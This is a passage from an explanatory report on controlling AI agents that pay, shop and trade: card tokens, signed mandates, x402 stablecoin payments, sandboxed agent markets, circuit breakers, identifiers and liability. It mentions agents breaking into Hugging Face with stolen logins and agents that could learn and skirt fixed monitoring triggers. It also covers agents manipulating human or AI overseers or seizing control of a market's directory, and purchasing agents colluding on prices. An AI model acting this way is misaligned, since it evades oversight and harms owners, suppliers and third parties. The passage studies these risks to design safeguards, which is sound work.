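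The agent finds a chair for $200 and presents the token at the shop's checkout. According to Eco, Mastercard's network checks that the agent's session is still open, that the price is within the limit and that the token covers this shop. The bank then approves or declines the payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that both the bank and the shop know an agent is involved. Devin Corr, Mastercard's head of investor relations, says in MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind* that merchants can also block an agent before it reaches their website.

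Visa's equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce, also relies on tokens. In June Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, so that shops and agents can check whether to trust each other. Reid and colleagues found no candidate with both the standing and the funding to issue identities to agents in general. The card networks seem to have both, but only for issuing identities to agents that shop.

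### What the customer signed

An ordinary payment record shows how much money went to whom, but not what the customer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, records that request in a mandate, a digital document signed with a secret key so that anyone can detect later changes.

In the original version, an intent mandate states what the agent may buy while its owner is away, such as one office chair for up to $250. A cart mandate lists the exact goods and the price. The shop signs it to commit to the offer, and the owner, if present, signs it to accept. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the owner was present.

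Mastercard and Google have since introduced Verifiable Intent, which is aligned with AP2. It combines the customer's identity, his instruction and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. If the customer approved the cart, the shop can send the goods without asking him anything more, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If the agent acted alone, the shop can compare the cart with the instruction and decide whether to ask the customer first.

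A signature proves that an instruction is genuine, but not that the agent is using it for the first time. If an agent presents the same mandate to fifty shops, each shop sees one valid purchase. Only the network or the bank sees all fifty, so one of them has to count how many times the mandate has been used.

### Fifty chairs

Now suppose that the shop's confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent treats the order as failed and tries again, until it has ordered the chair 50 times for a total of $10,000. Every order passes the $250 check, so the monthly limit has to stop them, as a running total would have stopped HanMag's small trades. The number of orders that go through is:

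orders approved = spending limit / price, rounded down

If the monthly limit is $500 and each chair costs $200, the bank approves two orders and declines the other 48. Without a monthly limit, the man would depend on the bank's fraud software and his credit limit. With $6,000 of credit left, he could buy 30 chairs.

A card number that works only once would have stopped the agent after it bought the first chair. But The Paypers reports that Mastercard does not support such numbers as a solution for agents and regards them as a stopgap until tokens are in place. One drawback is that a one-time number looks like any other card to the shop, which can't tell from it that an agent is paying.

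The man still has an extra chair to deal with. Approving a card payment usually only reserves the money, which the shop collects when it sends the goods. If the shop notices the duplicate that evening, it can cancel the order and no money moves.

If the chair has already left the warehouse, he can try to return it. If the shop refuses, he can dispute the payment with his bank, which may take the money back from the shop's bank through a chargeback. The shop can contest this with evidence, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. If the shop has gone bankrupt, its bank normally has to cover the refund. Like a clearing house's rules, the card network's rules specify in advance who must pay if another party can't.

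However, customers usually dispute a charge because of fraud, missing or faulty goods, or a processing error such as being charged twice for one order. An agent's mistake in placing two separate orders doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The man can produce a signed instruction for one chair, but the shop can answer that it received a valid token and delivered what the agent ordered. Eco says that the bank bears fraud losses on properly issued tokens and that customers keep their chargeback rights, but nobody has committed fraud here. American debit-card law protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, but generally not against those made by a person to whom they gave the card, and it is uncertain whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

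Verifiable Intent can therefore show what the man authorised, but it doesn't settle whether he, the shop, a bank or the agent's developer should pay. Who pays affects how people behave. If banks refunded every mistake, owners would have little reason to set tight limits. If owners always paid, developers would have less reason to prevent duplicates, even though only they can fix the program.

### The same order in stablecoins

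The crypto exchange Coinbase released a payment protocol called x402 in May 2025. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with this code, a price, the tokens it accepts and a payment address. The agent's wallet software signs a transfer for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the signed transfer attached. The seller, or a company working for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain. The seller receives the money within seconds and provides the service.

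Neither side needs a bank account or a contract with a card network, which makes very small payments practical. An agent can buy a weather report for one cent, whereas the fixed part of a typical card fee is many times that. Disputing a one-cent payment would also cost far more than it could recover. But a faulty program can make small payments very quickly, and at 100 one-cent payments a second it would spend $86,400 in a day.

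If the furniture shop accepted x402, the agent could repeat its mistake there too. With the most common stablecoins, each signed transfer contains a number that the token's software accepts only once, so the shop can't cash the same transfer twice. But if the agent signs a new transfer for each of its 50 attempts, the blockchain treats them as 50 separate purchases.

| | Card through Agent Pay | Stablecoin through x402 |
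|---|---|---|
| How the owner gives consent | Enrols the agent with his bank and confirms an instruction | Puts money in a wallet and lets the agent's software sign |
| Orders paid with a $500 limit or balance | 2, for $400 | 2, for $400 |
| Orders paid with no limit on the total and $10,000 available | Up to 50, unless the bank steps in | 50, for $10,000 |
| Who can return the money | The shop, or the banks through a dispute | The shop |
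| What the record shows | Payment, agent and signed instruction | Payment and wallet addresses |

A wallet that holds only $500 caps the loss as firmly as a card limit, and no bank has to enforce it. Owners can also use wallet software that restricts what the agent may sign, but they have to set up the software themselves and run it separately from the agent so that one fault can't disable both.

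The larger difference is that after a stablecoin payment, no bank can make the shop return the $200, though the shop can choose to. A buyer who knows the seller only by a wallet address may not know whom to ask for a refund or whom to sue. A stablecoin's issuer can freeze tokens, but it doesn't offer to settle disputes over purchases.

The blockchain permanently records all 50 payments, but it doesn't record what the owner asked for. AP2 also supports stablecoin payments, so a buyer and seller could attach mandates that preserve the instruction. The blockchain checks only whether the right key signed the transfer, which is why OpenAI's agent could spend coins from a wallet that nobody had given it.

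Buyers and sellers could add the missing protection by using escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. The third party would then have to decide whether an order for a second chair was a mistake, and so would take over much of a card network's job.

The card networks are also moving towards stablecoins. Mehra (2026), in *Earnings review*, describes Agent Pay for Machines, a Mastercard service for continuous payments between machines by card, bank account or stablecoin. Mastercard is working on it with more than 30 firms. Corr, however, sees no use for stablecoins when people pay shops. If Mastercard extended its dispute rules to stablecoin payments on its network, a buyer's protection would depend less on the kind of money used and more on which company carried the payment. Mehra promises permissions and fast settlement, but doesn't mention refunds.

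### Many partners, few purchases

All of this has had little testing in practice. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa has nearly 50 live AI partners and expects to double that number within months. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. On its October earnings call, chief executive Ryan McInerney said agent purchases would remain "very small" beside the rest of the business over the next four quarters. Visa expects automatic invoice payments between companies to be among the first uses to catch on.

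Mastercard gives no count either. Its management said in the autumn that agent transactions were growing every week but were not yet significant, and a few weeks later Corr still described them as immaterial. In July the company cited research estimating that agents made 0.4% of global online purchases by number and 0.2% by value. If those figures are right, the average purchase through an agent is worth about half as much as the average online purchase.

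Shoppers seem to want an agent's advice more than they want it to buy for them. Mastercard cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, in which 85% were open to an agent's help with shopping but far fewer would let it complete the purchase. With so few purchases, a low number of disputes would be weak evidence that the networks could cope with a fault in a popular agent. A single bad update could leave thousands of banks handling the same kind of dispute over duplicate orders in one week.

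### Who may act on an account

Regulators haven't settled these arguments in advance. In *Agents of change*, a speech from June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England lists open questions, including how customers can securely give consent to an agent, especially for several transactions (Breeden, 2026). With an instruction like her example, "refill my fridge", the customer agrees once, and the agent may then buy from five shops every week for a year. This mandate is harder to check than one for a single chair because the agent has to decide what counts as full.

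She also asks how to settle disputes and assign liability when a payment is erroneous as well as when it is fraudulent, which is the problem facing the man with two chairs. Her remaining concern is that AI companies and payment systems are all developing their own protocols, which could leave customers in "walled gardens" where an agent can use only certain shops or cards. The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt. Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does, so asking the customer to confirm each purchase is not much of a solution.

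American banks block outside companies' agents from working and making transactions inside customers' accounts, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in," said Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, citing the risk to clients and the bank.

This is compatible with issuing tokens to agents. An agent that logs in with a customer's password may be able to do anything the customer can, including emptying the savings account, and the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. An agent with a token can only spend within the token's limits, and the bank can recognise it. But blocking other companies' agents also keeps customers in the bank's own app, so the same rule can be both a sensible precaution and one of Breeden's walled gardens.

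Banks have become stricter with their own agents too, in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' mostly unnamed sources say that banks now limit how long an agent can run and how much work it can do, and keep passwords and activity records out of its reach. They are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started. Some are studying how to detect when an agent uses an employee's login. Because a bank may depend on an agent for fraud detection or loan processing, at least some are testing backups for the hours after a shutdown. No bank had suffered such an incident at the time of the report. These controls are possible because each bank owns its agents and the systems they run on, so they don't cover a customer's agent that buys 50 chairs elsewhere.

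### A common language without a rulebook

AI companies are trying to reduce the fragmentation. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba handed agent technologies to the neutral Agentic AI Foundation, according to Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation*. The next month, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rivals were working together on protocols to let their agents communicate.

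Common protocols would help shops, which now face what Mastercard's chief executive called a patchwork. They would also help investigators if every message carried an identifier that both sides kept. But they don't give anyone the power to stop an agent. *Ungovernable By Definition*, a blog post, makes this point about Anthropic's MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Google's A2A, which lets agents delegate tasks to each other. Both spread quickly because anyone could adopt them without a licence or certification, which also left their creators with no authority over how people use them. In September 2026 OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched agent platforms that support MCP but run on different chips and different models.

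A card network also has a technical standard for its messages, but a bank must sign a contract before it can send any, and the network can fine or expel a bank that breaks the rules. Visa and Mastercard are operators because of this membership requirement more than the message format. The requirement also excludes people, costs merchants money and gives two companies a great deal of power, which are among the reasons for building something like x402.

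### After the money stops

A card network can decline the purchase of the third chair, and its members can refund the second. If enough agents were registered, the network could presumably suspend every token belonging to a faulty shopping program, regardless of who owned the agents. It also sees purchases by many owners' agents at many shops, so it could notice a fault that no single owner would recognise. Hardly anyone else in the agent economy can see activity across so many owners and shops.

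It can only recover the payment, though. If the shop has already sent 50 chairs to a small flat, a full refund doesn't remove them or pay for a driver to collect them. If the agent pays $30 for a mailing service and sends 10,000 customers the wrong price list, the bank can recover the $30, but the customers still have the emails and some may already have placed orders. If the agent pays $5 for a coding tool and uses it to delete a database, the refund covers only the price of the tool, not the loss of the data.

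Even a tight spending limit may do little to contain the damage from an agent's payment, because the amount paid may be a tiny part of the harm it makes possible. A share buyer, by contrast, can't lose more than the order's price. Some harmful payments would also look like good business. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which purchasing agents from several companies agree never to pay suppliers more than a certain price. Every payment would be within its limit and follow the buyer's instruction to find the lowest price, but the suppliers would lose income and the companies would risk an antitrust case.

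Cutting off an agent's money can sometimes stop the agent itself as well as its purchases. An agent that pays for each request to its language model through x402 stops when its wallet is empty, which is quicker than waiting for a cloud company to act on an unpaid monthly bill. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen passwords and other people's accounts, so a declined payment would not have slowed them. An agent with an ordinary mailbox can also keep sending emails without buying anything.

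## Proposals to give agents exchange-style controls

A card network can refuse an agent's payment, but it has no power over the agent's emails or code. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed an operator with much broader powers. It would run a market built for agents, and could check, record and halt most of what the agents do with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the market. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, describes most of the safety controls.

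### A market with walls

In programming, a sandbox is a closed-off space where a program can run without affecting anything else. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind use the word for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. The most important property of such a sandbox is its permeability, meaning how far events inside can affect the outside economy and the reverse. If agents in an impermeable sandbox bid prices up to absurd levels, nobody outside would suffer. In an unplanned, fully permeable sandbox, agents take part in the ordinary economy, and their crashes can spread to everyone else. The researchers think the world is heading for something close to this.

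Researchers who propose sandboxes for agents want them to have gateways, which are openings that the operator defines, monitors and can close. A fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", they write, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents read outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the web, and that people check payments, code and outgoing messages before these take effect outside the sandbox.

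A market like this would make the café owner's agent safer to use but more limited. The gateway might accept a booking only if it stated a date and a maximum price, so the agent could no longer agree to "$280 plus parts". But the agent could choose only among repair firms that had joined, even if a nearby repairer outside the market was cheaper. Its request would also have fixed fields, like an order on an exchange, so it couldn't describe an unusual fault that the form didn't allow for.

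Tomašev and colleagues call this tension the leakage problem. The market is valuable only because it affects the real world, but any channel through which it does so can also spread a failure. They also doubt that human checks would be enough, because agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people at the gateway. Checking 6,000 outgoing messages an hour, at a minute each, would require 100 people working at all times.

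They propose starting with narrow, controllable uses and learning which openings are safe. In the earlier paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggest trials on a university campus's energy grid or a city's fleet of delivery vehicles. These are sensible starting points because the useful actions, such as charging a battery or changing a route, are known beforehand. For the same reason, we would learn little from a successful trial about agents that write emails. Reid and colleagues describe a similar choice for organisations entering open environments. They can tightly restrict what an agent may do, or keep it general-purpose and accept patchy governance.

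A separate currency for agents would be a weaker barrier. Suppose agents trade in credits, and each owner can convert at most $1,000 into credits per day. If 5,000 owners' agents get into a runaway auction, they can bring in at most $5 million of outside money a day, however high the bids go. Tomašev and colleagues suggest some human oversight of the conversions. The limit would not stop a leaked file from leaving the market, because that can happen without anyone paying for it.

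No single operator can keep such a market sealed either, because its permeability depends on what every participant chooses. If nine firms use the gateway but a tenth connects its agents directly to the web, a hostile instruction can reach the nine through the tenth.

### From a rate limit to a full pause

The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* would work at several scales, so that a small problem would not require a general halt.

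| Scale | What the operator could do | Closest control in financial markets |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Raise its fees or limit how often it can call other software | Cap on the messages a trading firm may send |
| One part of the market | Slow its traffic or raise its fees | Pause in a single share |
| The whole market | Pause all non-essential activity | Market-wide circuit breaker |

Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and rapid creation of new tools. After a halt, normal activity would resume only once the operator had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. By contrast, CME's pause in 2010 ended after five seconds, before anyone knew what had caused the fall. Waiting for a diagnosis could make a halt much longer. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in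 to learn that its agents were responsible.

An agent is also harder to pause than trading in a share. Someone who can't sell a share for five minutes still owns it, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a flight may have cancelled the old ticket without buying the new one. It may also have given part of the job to another agent, which keeps working. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track delegated tasks and have safe procedures for restarting them.

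They also suggest a very small tax on each interaction, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 200 messages would cost its owner 20 cents, while a runaway agent that sends a million would cost $1,000, giving the owner a reason to notice. The tax would not deter an agent spending from someone else's wallet, and the researchers accept that it has its own risks.

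None of the proposed triggers is as clear as a price. A breaker set off by rapid tool creation might have tripped repeatedly during the surge in AI-written tools that Stein measured, although nothing had gone wrong. In the break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents acted so slowly that a limit loose enough for ordinary use would probably have missed them. A breaker set off by agents taking over other people's machines would have had a better chance of catching them.

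False alarms add up quickly in a large population:

false alarms per day = number of healthy agents × share of them flagged by mistake

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy agents each day, it will raise 1,000 false alarms a day in a population of a million. If it also catches ten faulty agents, about 99% of its alarms are false. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take people more than 250 hours a day.

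Tomašev and colleagues would leave most of this work to software. AI overseers would watch the market, and a second automated system would place temporary holds on suspicious accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence. Human experts would see only the hardest or most serious cases. Most false alarms would then cause only a short delay, though even that could matter a great deal if a hospital were ordering medicines.

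The overseers might also share the weaknesses of the agents they watch, especially if both run on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues say that their layers of defence work well together only if they fail for largely different reasons. That condition is hard to meet when so many agents rely on the same few models.

### When traders see a halt coming

Even with a perfect measure, a known threshold can hasten the selling it is supposed to stop. If trading in a share stops after a 10% fall and the share is already down 9%, a fund that has to raise cash that day may sell at once, because it might not be able to sell later. Its sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next fund a stronger reason to hurry. Agents could react to a traffic limit in the same way. An agent with 500 bookings to make may do best to send them all immediately if it expects the operator to slow the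 market soon.

Even so, a pause may prevent more selling than it causes, and traders can't rush to sell before a halt they don't expect. Tomašev and colleagues also propose changing the triggers and keeping them secret, but for a different reason. They expect capable agents to learn a fixed limit and stay just below it, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. They compare secret triggers to financial audits.

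But secrecy can also drive buyers away, as uncertainty about cancelled trades did in 2010, and CME's "no bust" range shows the value of clear rules set in advance. An operator of an agent market could perhaps keep the trigger secret but publish what would happen to unfinished transactions in a halt. An owner would then know that a confirmed booking was safe, even if her agent could not predict the next halt.

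### The Bank of England's question

Financial markets may need such controls first, since AI agents have begun to trade in them. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. She worried that agents might respond in similar ways to the same prompt and so amplify a fall. At the time, trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

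The Bank had already told Parliament in April that it was testing for this kind of herding, in response to the Treasury Committee's complaint that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. In October the Bank and the FCA published a survey of AI in British finance. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions, and the Bank warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

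The Bank is studying herding through Project Logos, a simulation it is building with Germany's Bundesbank and the BIS. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the simulation will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with ones that follow simple rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a summary sheet for the project, the partners will also explore ways to change the agents' behaviour, and they plan a proof of concept and a report. BIS announced the project in June 2026 and lists it as ongoing, so it does not yet help to answer Breeden's question. Because it studies how agents divide money among investments, it may reveal more about slow herding than about a crash that lasts minutes.

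### Four hundred agents and a fake headline

A simulation by Wang and Saxena (2026), two researchers at Texas A&M University, is more directly relevant to halts. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, they first tested how three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, would manage a single shareholding. All three models sold the entire holding after reading one fake headline. They also sold all of it after reading the text of a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

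Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of simulated agents that made the same decisions into an artificial market. With 400 agents, a fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. If 400 agents hold 500 shares each, for example, the market has to absorb 200,000 shares at once. If they could sell only a tenth of their holdings per cycle, it would have to absorb only 20,000 at a time, and someone might discover the hoax before the agents sold the rest.

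In another test, a crash the size of the 2010 crash was already under way, and there was no false news. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

The pause that American exchanges now apply to shares of large companies never triggered in the 300 runs with a fake headline. Two other controls removed both effects: a freeze on an agent's orders that took effect without first querying its language model, and a hard limit on losses enforced by separate software. Wang and Saxena report that this held across 15 variations of the simulation. Exchanges might therefore do better to require controls on each trading agent than to rely on their own pauses, much as Rule 15c3-5 requires checks at each broker.

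The effect of a freeze depends on what the frozen agents would otherwise have done. In the simulation they were about to sell, so freezing them protected the price. In May 2010 many firms' programs shut down when they could have been buying, and the fall in prices got worse. If AI agents become an important source of bids, a rule that freezes them all could remove the buyers along with the sellers. The simulated agents also followed decisions the models had made beforehand, so they presumably could not rush to sell ahead of an expected freeze.

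In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the economist Markus Brunnermeier calls for segmented markets that preserve a human fallback, in case people can't understand or reliably predict what AI traders will do. If trading among agents were halted, everyone else could still have a place to trade. As with the DeepMind sandbox, someone would have to decide how much trade to allow between the segments. Panic may also spread through prices that both sides can see, even if no agent crosses from one segment to the other.

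### Identifiers, and agents that never joined

To hold anyone responsible, an operator must know whose agent did what. Tomašev and colleagues suggest decentralised identifiers, which an agent or its owner controls without relying on a central authority. Each identifier leads to a file with the keys that others need to check the agent's signature. Signatures show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who owns it. Similarly, the ledger that recorded The DAO theft did not show who owned the accounts involved.

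*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes closing this gap with a central directory. Before an agent could enter the market, its owner would have to link the agent's identifier to a verified legal identity. The rule would also cover any agents that agent created, so an owner could not escape responsibility by having one agent start another.

Identifiers could also carry a reputation. A marketplace might sign a statement that an agent has completed 300 sales, which a new buyer could verify without contacting the marketplace. But one person could create 1,000 agents and have them trade with each other to build good records. To prevent this, the earlier paper proposes proof that each account belongs to a different person, through either vouching by verified people or an iris scan. Many people would object to that much identification, so Tomašev and colleagues add cryptographic proofs that reveal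 only what a deal requires. For example, an agent could prove that it has enough money to pay without revealing its budget to a seller who might then raise the price.

The operator would record the agents' actions in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. Standard logs would also include the instructions an agent received and the tools it used, which would help the café link an email to the instruction behind it. British regulators are moving towards a duty to report failures. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. If OpenAI had had such a duty, someone outside the company might have learned of the warnings in May and June, but the FCA oversees financial firms, not AI laboratories.

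All this applies only to agents whose owners have registered them. The researchers' boldest proposal is that governments could make it illegal to deal with an unregistered agent. Such a law would bind the hotel or shop dealing with the agent, so it would not need to reach the agent's owner, who might be abroad or unknown. Card networks get much of their power in the same way, by binding the banks on both sides of a payment.

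A hotel can obey this law only if it can recognise an agent, and for most commercial agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that they disclose what they are by default. The law also wouldn't have made a difference at Hugging Face, because an agent that breaks into a server doesn't need the server's owner to agree to a deal.

Owners might also join for the benefits of membership. Tomašev and colleagues think that agent markets may attract users through safer transactions and easier coordination. In their later paper, they acknowledge that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win customers. They hope that certified agents could charge more. This works if customers can see the benefit, as they can with a secure website, but they may not care about risks that fall mainly on strangers. Reid and colleagues identify some gaps that neither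 individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, and leave policymakers to decide whether to intervene.

A central directory and a system-wide pause would also be valuable targets, because whoever took control of them could expel rivals, hide their own agents' actions or shut down the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that the agents themselves could take control. They call for ways to hold the people in charge accountable but don't offer a design.

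### Bonds, insurance and liability

On an exchange, traders post margin before anything goes wrong. The closest equivalent in *Distributional AGI Safety* is a bond that an agent must deposit with a third party before accepting a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or into an insurance pool.

If an agent posts a $5,000 bond before moving a company's customer records and deletes them instead, the company gets $5,000 quickly, without a lawsuit, but restoring the records may cost $80,000. A clearing house can use years of price movements to estimate how much margin it needs, and Nasdaq's estimate was still badly wrong in 2018. Nobody has a comparable history of what agents delete. A very large bond would cover more of the losses but keep small owners out of the market.

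Another difficulty is that the overseer has to decide whether the agent was careless, whereas a clearing house only has to establish that a member hasn't paid. Korean courts spent more than nine years on the question of who was at fault in HanMag's case. An AI judge would be much faster, but the researchers warn that agents could manipulate it, and they want independent bodies to provide and test such judges.

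Insurance spreads a loss across many owners. If losses are independent, the lowest premium that covers them is:

premium = chance of a loss in a year × size of the loss

Suppose each of 10,000 agent owners has a 0.2% chance of causing $50,000 of damage in a year. The premium is 0.002 × $50,000 = $100, and the insurer collects $1 million, enough for the 20 losses it expects. But if all the agents use one tool and a faulty update makes them all cause the damage, the claims come to $500 million. The insurer would need a great deal of capital or a cap on what it pays for a shared failure, and a cap could leave the victims of the largest accidents with the least cover.

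Insurers can still reduce the number of accidents. Tomašev and colleagues want them to charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those with poor controls, which would shut the refused agents out of any market that required cover. An insurer might, for example, insist that separate software enforce an agent's spending limit. The market's operator would then have an ally with its own money at stake. Korea's exchange had no such ally when its capital backed the members' fund.

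Liability law determines who has to pay when there is no bond or the bond is too small. Assigning responsibility is difficult because an agent can cause harm for many reasons. Tomašev and colleagues list seven, including a fault in the model, bad data in the request, a malicious user and an attack by another agent. Under strict liability, the owner would have to pay for harm her agent caused even if she had been careful. The victim would not need to identify the cause, and the owner could try to recover the money from the developer. The argument for this rule is that the owner chose to use the agent and could have bought insurance, while the victim had no part in the decision.

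For harm that several agents cause together, both DeepMind papers draw on company law, which can hold a firm responsible for what its employees do jointly. Tomašev and colleagues would treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity. But unlike a company, which has a registered address and usually some assets, a group of agents that formed for an afternoon may have neither, so the victim would still need to identify the owners behind it. A victim who wins a claim may still not be paid in full. Korea's exchange recovered only about 8% of what HanMag's estate owed it. Strict liability therefore works best with compulsory insurance or a bond, which someone must have the authority to require.

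### What exists so far

Much of this has not been built. Tomašev and colleagues write that many of their measures still need development, and that their framework is for a future network of agents much larger than today's. The earlier paper points to some existing components, which cover identity and trade but not halts. They are working formats for identifiers and signed credentials, the MCP and A2A protocols, and early frameworks for auctions between agents.

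The simpler controls don't need a new market or a new law, but they are missing in many places too. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven came with published code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Academic prototypes may well be built less carefully than commercial products, but Wang and Saxena also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. Meanwhile, the brokerage app Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

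The card networks still have the most complete working system, which uses limited tokens and signed instructions, but it covers only payments. The FCA plans to work with companies, AI laboratories and other regulators on a framework for agents in finance, according to Legal 500. The framework would cover an agent's identity, the authority its owner has given it, how it carries out transactions and who is accountable. The FCA could require banks and brokers to follow it because they already answer to the regulator, but it has no such authority over a café owner who downloads OpenClaw.
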